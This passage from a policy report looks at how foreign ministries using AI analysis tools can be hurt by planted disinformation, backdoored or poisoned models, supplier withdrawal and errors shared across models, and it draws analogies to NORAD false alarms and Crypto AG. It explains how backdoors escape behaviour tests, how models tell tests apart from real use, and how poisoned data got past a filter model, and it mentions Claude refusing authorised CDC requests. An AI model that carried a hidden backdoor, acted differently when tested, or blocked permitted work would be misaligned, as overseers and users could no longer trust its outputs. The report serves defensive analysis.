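Such operations routinely copy their stories to other sites. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 that pass through so many layers of sites that they eventually appear in search results.

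If each of the six checks caught half of the stories that reached it, one story in 64 would get through, though the minister might not act on it. A rival that planted two stories a week would get one through about every 32 weeks. If AI agents wrote both the summary and the cable with no human in between, the checks at the reading and cable stages would disappear, and one story in 16 would get through, or about one every eight weeks. These rates are invented and probably overstate how well the embassy's checks would work, because a story good enough to fool the press officer is also more likely to fool her colleagues.

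A claim from an unknown website becomes much harder to catch once it is in an embassy cable, because later searches will show the ministry's own embassy as its source. The ministry can limit the damage by keeping a link to the original article in the cable and correcting the stored copy if the claim turns out to be false.

### What detection can do

Testing a model's behaviour is the simplest way to look for tampering, and it works best for detecting a general bias. The State Department has a test called CCP-Narrative-Bench, which Banerjee and Aarne believe can reliably identify systematic bias. Estonia's state-sponsored language institute has ranked dozens of models by how well they avoid taking positions that Russia promotes, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

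Such tests can still miss biased wording. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that looked neutral in conventional tests had stable leanings on the war in Ukraine, for example in how they framed events and which place names they used. This matters in diplomacy because using one side's name for a disputed town can look like accepting that side's claim to it.

Behaviour tests are weak against backdoors because the tester has to find the trigger. If the trigger is one of 50,000 place names and the ministry tries 500 of them, it has a 1 percent chance of finding it. An attacker can also make the backdoor require both the place name and a second trigger, such as the ministry's standing instructions, so that it stays hidden when the developer tests the model elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models distinguish tests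 from real use more often than they did a year earlier, which may also make testing less reliable.

A ministry could instead look inside the model. The largest public effort to develop such inspection was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Its teams tried to detect backdoors ("trojans") in finished models without relying on access to the training data. A ministry that obtains a model from somebody else is in a similar position.

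*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. In weight analysis, researchers look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and worked best on small models when the researchers had other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. In trigger inversion, researchers work backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. This was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing.

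Finding a trigger does not prove that somebody planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" just as he would planted ones. The existence of a weakness may therefore matter more to a ministry than who caused it, unless the ministry is deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

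Reese and colleagues write that traditional methods of detecting backdoors are obsolete for large language models, because the possible inputs are so numerous and new triggers can be subtle, such as abstract ideas instead of fixed phrases. Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that behaviour tests miss, but they agree that an attacker could design a backdoor to evade this. Examining the model requires its weights, so a ministry that rents its model would have to rely on the supplier to carry out the inspection or allow it.

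Checking where data came from could keep some poisoned documents out of training. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their training data, and believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda this way. But banning sites does not remove copies of their content published elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site.

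GDI found a similar limit with web searches. When it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, answers that drew on search results from those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the test was too small to rule out an effect.

Checking the training data for poisoned examples may not work against a skilled attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe backdoors that a model can acquire by generalising from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

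Provenance checks are more dependable for the finished model. The developer can publish a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single number. A ministry that runs its own copy can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. This would show whether someone had swapped or edited the weights after release, but not whether the developer had trained the model on poisoned data.

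Officials can also compare models from different developers, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. This works well against a backdoor in one company's model, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in both, but poorly against false claims on the web, since both models may find the same three websites. Claude and Mistral, made by companies on different continents, repeated GDI's claims at almost the same rate. An officer should therefore not count two models' agreement about an obscure port as two sources. Disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, because untampered models often give different advice, but it can help her choose which items to check by hand.

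Since any of these methods can miss something, ministries also need to monitor what the system does in daily use. If they find a backdoor, they may be unable to repair the model. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, and a model that seems clean after treatment may still be partly vulnerable. It would be safer to switch to another model, if the ministry has one ready.

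## What happens if the supplier, or another government, withdraws the system?

A ministry that loses its model can often install another within days, but the replacement may be older, and staff have to rebuild whatever they had tailored to the original. The US State Department went through this in early 2026, after the American president, rather than the supplier or a foreign state, ordered federal agencies to stop using the supplier's products.

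### How StateChat lost Claude

The order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

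The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage, subvert or spy on a system. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

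The State Department moved much faster than that. An internal message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and within days StateChat switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's to May 2024, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). In the 13 months between those dates, Trump won a presidential election and Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria. Retrieval could supply newer documents, but without it, an officer who asked a general question about Syria might have received an answer that treated Assad as president.

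Nextgov/FCW reported that staff who had built their own versions of the chatbot on Claude had to move them to another approved model by 6 March, a week after the president's order. The department has not published how much work this took. If 5,000 people had each spent three hours on it, the total would have been 15,000 hours, less than the 20,000 hours that the Technology Modernization Fund says StateChat saves every week.

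Learning a new model's weaknesses takes longer than installing it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher behind the West Point experiment, expects a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after a switch to a new model. Staff may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The replacement may also give different advice.

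The U.S. State Department's earlier choices probably made the switch easier. It had built a shared platform that can house several products, an approach it now recommends to other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). It had also worked with four major AI laboratories. But the department counts more than 120 projects that staff have built on the platform, including crisis-management tools for life-threatening situations. A future change will be harder if many of these projects depend on how one particular model behaves.

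Officials wrote in a memo that the US State Department's StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now" (Free Malaysia Today, *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*). OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), but GPT-4.1 is still the last model that the department or the press has publicly linked to StateChat.

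### Could a supplier turn a model against its user?

The government based its case on what Anthropic might do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon also objected to the restrictions themselves. It would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

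Evidence in the California case contradicted the claim about interference during an operation. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which runs on military systems the company can't access. Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

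The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, since a well-made backdoor can escape testing. But any other AI supplier could do the same, and the government singled out Anthropic only because it no longer trusted the company.

A supplier can also block authorised work without sabotage. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the version adapted for government. Anthropic worked with its partners to solve the problem. A diplomat preparing for talks on chemical weapons could meet similar refusals. A ministry that rents its model over the internet has less protection than the Pentagon, because the supplier controls the model.

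Critics replied that Congress had meant the supply-chain rule for foreign adversaries. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by O'Brien and Toropin, former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote that the rule should protect the country from companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argues that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

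Thayer's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. The government's conduct also suggests that it did not genuinely fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

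Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to separate cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the designation made under a law on military and intelligence systems. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open disagreements over contract terms. Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would be inadequate. Lin also barred the administration from enforcing the wider cut-off across government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

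On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also believed the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not over the company's support for regulation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

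The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motives and also applied different laws. The appeals judges were more willing to let the president and the defence secretary weigh the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. If being a black box were enough to justify the supply-chain-risk label, it could apply to almost any AI supplier. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

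Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

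For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies can buy it again. On 27 October the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a 40 percent discount on Claude for federal agencies (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The State Department could return to Claude but does not have to.

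### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for all customers, in the US and abroad, days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

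Fable 5 was widely available again by 1 July. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also temporarily limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

The immediate harm to foreign ministries was probably small, because few could have built anything important on models that were a few days old, and the order did not cover older versions of Claude. But it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model without notice, and that the supplier might have to cut off everyone else too. Such an order could even disrupt an American system. More than half of the State Department's workforce is hired locally at its posts, and most of these staff are foreign nationals, so the department would have needed an exemption to keep them on an affected model.

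If the fisheries officer's ministry rents an American model while it negotiates with the United States, Washington could threaten to cut off the service just before the talks. Carrying out the threat would give every other foreign customer a reason to leave American suppliers, which is a large risk to take over a fishing dispute. The June order is evidence that the US government will accept such risks when it sees a security danger, but not that it would do so to gain an advantage in a negotiation.

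In an earlier case, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. According to press reports, the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

Some governments want more of their AI to be built or run domestically. A state-owned company operates the PLAIN platform for Germany's Foreign Office. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model in 2025, Apertus, whose weights anyone can download. A foreign government cannot recall a model's weights once a ministry has them, but it can restrict later versions and the chips needed to run the model.

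A domestic model may also be weaker than the best American ones, so a ministry could give up some quality every day to guard against a withdrawal that may never come. Many of the strongest models with published weights are Chinese. A ministry that downloads one is safe from being cut off by its developer, but it has to consider the biases and possible backdoors from its training.

### Accidental outages

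Systems also fail by accident. Several large services, including Microsoft 365, broke down within a week in mid-November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the companies and the US government had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed one of the failures, at the National Security Agency, to patching software flaws that AI had found.

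An accidental outage and a deliberate withdrawal have the same effect on an officer with a meeting in an hour. After an accident, though, the supplier wants its customer back and usually restores the service within hours or days. A government order lasts until the government lifts it or a court strikes it down, and the supplier may not be allowed to help. A ministry can wait out most accidents, but after an order it should start moving to another system at once.

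Officials may not know at first whether an outage is accidental or deliberate. An outage that affects thousands of unrelated companies is probably an accident, while one that affects only a ministry's account on the night before a negotiation deserves suspicion. Even then, the ministry should check with its supplier before blaming another state, because expired certificates and unpaid bills are fairly common causes.

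A broad failure of Microsoft 365 could be especially awkward for the British Foreign Office, because staff could lose both Copilot and the files they would need to do Copilot's work by hand.

### Comparing the remedies

A ministry can protect itself against withdrawal in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | Main cost | Helps most when | Fails to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Testing and approving every model, and keeping tools compatible with each | One supplier fails, raises its prices or falls out with the government | An outage or government order that affects all of them |
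| Self-hosted weights | Computers, electricity and specialist staff | A supplier or foreign government cuts off access | Failures in the ministry's own data centre, and a model that grows out of date |
| Contractual continuity | A higher price or a longer commitment | A supplier wants to retire a model or leave the business relationship | Orders that override the contract |
| Staff able to work without the tool | Regular practice and enough experienced people | Any kind of withdrawal, at least for a while | Tasks too large to do by hand in time |

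The best-supported remedy is to have several suppliers. The State Department had an alternative to Claude within days. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on a single supplier, O'Brien and Toropin report. But a reserve model has to be kept up to date, or it will be a year or more behind when users need it.

A second supplier helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year:

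0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that hosts both, the time both are down at once rises to more than four hours. Two American suppliers also answer to the same government, so a ministry outside the United States that worries about export orders would do better to pair an American model with one from another country.

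Self-hosting gives the strongest protection against a supplier's decision to withdraw the system, as the Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic shows. Much of its cost is fixed, so a ministry with 2,000 staff may need nearly as many specialists as one with 20,000. A small ministry could instead rent its everyday model and keep a simpler one on its own machines for emergencies. The backup would only need to handle the most urgent work, such as translation and searching past cables, but staff would have to test it regularly to know it still works.

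A continuity clause can require the supplier to give notice, keep a fixed version running for some months and help the agency move to a competitor. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon such help. The clause could also limit price rises, since an agency whose 40 percent discount ended would pay two-thirds more for the same use. The clause would not have helped Fable 5's customers in June, because a contract does not excuse a company from obeying an export order. It also would not have kept Claude in StateChat, because the customer ended that arrangement.

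Staff who can work without the tool are the only remedy that does not depend on another computer system. Practice takes little time. If StateChat saves a user 24 minutes a day, working without it four days a year would add about an hour and a half of work. Keeping enough people is more expensive. A ministry can replace a model in a few days, but a new desk officer may need years to learn what was conceded in the last three rounds of fisheries talks and why.

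## How are other systems that inform state decisions protected?

Governments had to protect systems that inform their decisions long before they used AI. Missile warning, diplomatic ciphers, satellite navigation and official statistics have all failed at times, and some of the safeguards that followed would also suit an AI analytical system.

### Nuclear early warning

A missile warning system has to raise the alarm during an attack and at no other time, and its users have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), puts the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes, and that of a submarine's missile at possibly less. The American system used two independent kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the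 missile itself. Some natural events resemble a missile motor in satellite data, but they do not appear on radar as an object flying towards North America.

Staff were used to sorting out doubtful signals. In 1979 they held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and they held another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four incidents reached the next level, which brought in senior commanders, and two of those involved false data that had not come from any sensor.

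On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian missile-warning command, and at two other command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Bomber crews boarded their planes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. A technician had put a training tape simulating an attack into a live NORAD computer. Radar sites reported no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and satellites had not confirmed any after six minutes. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

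A 47-cent computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. On 3 June the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

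Within minutes, staff at every command post decided that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts. Three days later the fault returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD had changed its software to catch the fault, but the change did not immediately identify the error, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president.

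Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* is less reassuring, noting that operators gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see data directly from satellites and some radars that showed no attack. On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called in senior commanders after everyone had apparently decided that the data were false, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The article adds that telephoning NORAD might not have helped if an AI had produced the screen and NORAD could not explain how.

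Both accounts suggest that people caught the error because they had something to check the screen against. An officer reading a brief can make a similar check only if the ministry gives her the original cables and enough time to read them.

Some of NORAD's fixes would also suit a ministry. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see the messages it was sending to other command posts, so it added a display of them. A ministry's administrators could keep the exact brief that each user received. NORAD also stopped using a blank attack warning as its test message. Foreign ministries face a similar risk when they hold crisis exercises with invented cables, because retrieval software could return one as a real report if it ended up in the live document store.

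Nuclear forces also use two-person rules. A 2013 US Air Force instruction, since replaced by *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), set up zones around nuclear weapons and their critical components where nobody could work alone. A ministry could require two people to approve any change to its system's standing instructions, fine-tuning examples or list of trusted websites. Such changes are rare enough that this would take little time. Having two people check every brief would use up much of the time the system saves.

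Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it. In a ministry, this would mean that the office pushing for a fisheries agreement does not decide which sources the AI system searches.

### Is a second AI model like a second sensor?

A radar can confirm a satellite's warning because the two rarely fail for the same reason. Two AI models are more likely to fail together, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

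Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The researchers tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using programs that read each model's internal activity to judge whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of program, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for the same family.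 With another type of program, that share was slightly higher for different families.

Suppose the fisheries officer thinks it equally likely that a claim about last year's catch is true or false. She has two models that each accept 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If the first accepts the claim, the chance that it is true rises from 50 to 82 percent. If the second also accepts it and its errors are independent, the chance rises to 95 percent. With a correlation of 0.26, both models accept 8.2 percent of false claims and 83.3 percent of true ones, so the chance is:

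0.833 / (0.833 + 0.082) ≈ 91 percent

The second model still helps her by cutting her remaining doubt from 18 to 9 percent. But with a correlation of 0.36 the result would be 90 percent, so choosing a model from a different family gains her only about one percentage point.

Larger groups of models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one short text followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes worth about two independent ones:

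9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. By the same measure, human annotators had about 5.8 effective votes on these questions, so their errors overlapped less than the models' errors.

Buying the most accurate models may make shared errors more common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports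 the same pattern.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer to diplomacy because some of its 568 forecasting questions were about geopolitics. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from different books.

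Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3 percent. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the result shows that every model in a very large and varied group can fail on the same question. Chen also found that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, so the choice of a second model matters more than the number of models.

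Two models given the same false cable are also more likely to make the same error. A second model is therefore an easy way to raise doubts about a claim, but its agreement is only weak evidence that the claim is true. To confirm a claim about the catch, the officer would do better to check the port's landing records or satellite pictures of the fishing fleet, or to telephone somebody who was there.

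### Diplomatic ciphers and Crypto AG

Diplomats use ciphers to keep their messages secret even if intercepted. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have generally assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher machine works, so secrecy has to depend on the key, a setting that the users can change. Governments test and certify the equipment before they use it. They also number the keys, lock them up, record who holds them and replace them often, and they may require two people to handle the most sensitive ones.

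These rules reduce the damage a traitor can do but can't eliminate it. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and continued until his arrest in 1985. The closest equivalents to those keys in an analytical system are the administrators' credentials, which may give access to the whole document store. Replacing credentials regularly would limit the value of a stolen one. In the Greek case, the attackers apparently used authentication keys that had been in a file since 2022.

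Guarding encryption keys does not protect messages if the supplier has weakened the machine. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement to run the Swiss company Crypto AG together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The company supplied encryption equipment to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, and its owners rigged the equipment so that they could easily break the codes, Daily Sabah (2020) reports.

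A supplier can weaken a cipher machine without the customer noticing. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a machine appears to have 2⁸⁰ possible keys, but its design lets someone who knows the flaw narrow them down to 2⁴⁰. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need about 38 million years to try 2⁸⁰ keys and about 18 minutes to try 2⁴⁰. An embassy and its ministry could still read each other's messages, so the machine would pass every test they normally run.

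Careless public statements by President Reagan and other officials made some customers suspicious, and in 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know he was selling rigged equipment. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. The CIA bought its share and continued until 2018.

Swiss neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers, though many presumably trusted the company partly because of it. The Swiss Parliament's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) reports that the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes itself, and did not warn customers. Its leaders did not even tell the director of the agency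 that succeeded it, according to the French version of the report (Swiss Parliament, 2020). The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek. By then Switzerland had benefited from it, notably when Libya held Swiss hostages, according to Swissinfo.

The Crypto AG case gives a ministry choosing an AI supplier reason to find out who owns the company, who can give it orders and whether either could change. A supplier from a friendly or neutral country may still be working for somebody else. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI company has done what Crypto AG did.

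Certification would give a ministry less assurance about a model than about a cipher. If a designer publishes a cipher, mathematicians can try to break it, and years of failed attempts are good evidence that it is strong. A ministry can publish or inspect a model's weights too, but the available tests for tampering may not find a well-hidden backdoor.

A rigged model would also harm its user differently than Crypto AG's machines did. Those machines did not have to send anything to the CIA, because embassies were already transmitting their encrypted messages by radio or cable. A rigged model running on a ministry's own computers, with no outside connection, would not give its maker a similar stream of messages, but it could still slant the ministry's briefs.

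### Satellite navigation

Aircraft, ships and armies use satellite navigation to find their position, and telephone networks and power grids use it to get the exact time. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive. An attacker with a fairly small transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

GPS jamming is usually obvious, so the main defence is another way to navigate. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu, in Estonia, turned back because of GPS interference, as the airport's approach procedures depended on GPS. Finnair suspended the route for about a month while the airport introduced an approach that worked without it. Aircraft had used radio beacons for decades before GPS, but a backup is useful only if it still exists where the pilot needs it. Similarly, a ministry's reserve model or experienced desk officers are a backup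 only for the subjects they cover.

Spoofing can be much harder to notice. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin tested it on a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. They sent false GPS signals that matched the real ones, slowly made them stronger, and then shifted the yacht's apparent position. The navigation equipment raised no alarm. The crew believed the yacht was drifting and steered it off course while trying to correct for the drift.

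Some satellite navigation receivers check whether the signals are plausible. A receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to calculate four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth satellite allows a check, because its signal should agree with the position calculated from the others. This works well when one satellite is faulty but fails if a spoofer imitates all the satellites consistently.

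Gorbett and colleagues developed a similar check for AI models and found a similar weakness. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If a model accepts both, a reviewer can tell that it is wrong about one without knowing the right answer. But if it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the set of claims. It would probably do worse against an attacker, who could keep a planted story free of contradictions.

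A ship or aircraft can also compare its satellite position with the position from an inertial system, which tracks movement from the vehicle's own acceleration and receives no outside signals. If GPS places a ship 3 kilometres from where it was a minute ago, the position must be wrong. But inertial systems drift, typically by a kilometre or two per hour in an airliner. If a spoofer shifts the GPS position by half a kilometre per hour, the error could be mistaken for this drift and reach 3 kilometres in six hours.

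A ministry would have the same difficulty if it compared each week's briefs with the previous week's. It would notice if the system suddenly began to recommend concessions, but it could miss an attacker changing the recommendations a little at a time. It should therefore also compare the briefs with a fixed reference, such as a set of old briefs that experienced officers have checked and that no update can alter.

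Cryptography solves part of the problem for navigation. Military receivers use encrypted signals, and Europe's Galileo system adds data to its open signal so that receivers can confirm the signal's origin. A ministry can similarly confirm the origin of its own cables. It can also confirm that a diplomatic note came from the other country's embassy, but this does not show that the note's contents are true.

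### Official economic statistics

Statistical offices protect the integrity of their figures partly through openness. They keep a figure secret until a fixed time, so that nobody can trade on it early or change it because it is embarrassing. They then release it to everyone at once, along with the methods used to produce it.

Officials' early access to government statistics is a weak point. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the release of the US jobs figures, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing them. He had been told the figures the evening before, and some investors correctly took his message as a sign that they were good. Britain's statistics office had ended ministers' early access to its figures the previous year, largely to preserve public trust.

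Argentina shows why openness matters. In 2007 its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and for several years the published inflation rate was far too low. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarkets' websites and found that they were rising by more than 20 percent a year, while the official rate was about 8 percent. The difference became hard to hide as it accumulated, because prices more than double in four years at 20 percent a year but rise by 36 percent at 8 percent. The government fined economists who published their own estimates, but shoppers could still see the prices.

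Honest statistical offices also publish their corrections. This makes errors visible but can put the officials who do it at political risk. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimate of the jobs added in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump, without giving evidence, accused its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the figures and fired her the same day. Large revisions are normal when employers respond late, but an office that feared punishment for them might be tempted to leave its first estimates uncorrected.

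A foreign ministry can't publish its briefs, but it can be open with its own staff. It could tell them which model they are using, when that model last changed and what standing instructions it receives. If somebody finds a false catch figure in a cable, the ministry could use its logs to find every brief that drew on the cable and send a correction to the readers. Staff would be more likely to report such errors if nobody punished the officer who had passed them on.

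This openness is risky because a leaked description of the system would help a rival rehearse an attack on it. A ministry might reasonably share the model's name and error record widely while limiting details of the filters that look for hidden instructions to a small group. It should not rely on that secrecy. Cryptographers likewise design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy has the machine.

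### How analytical systems differ

| System | Main threat | Can anyone check a correct answer? | Who owns the supply | How often it changes | How failure becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
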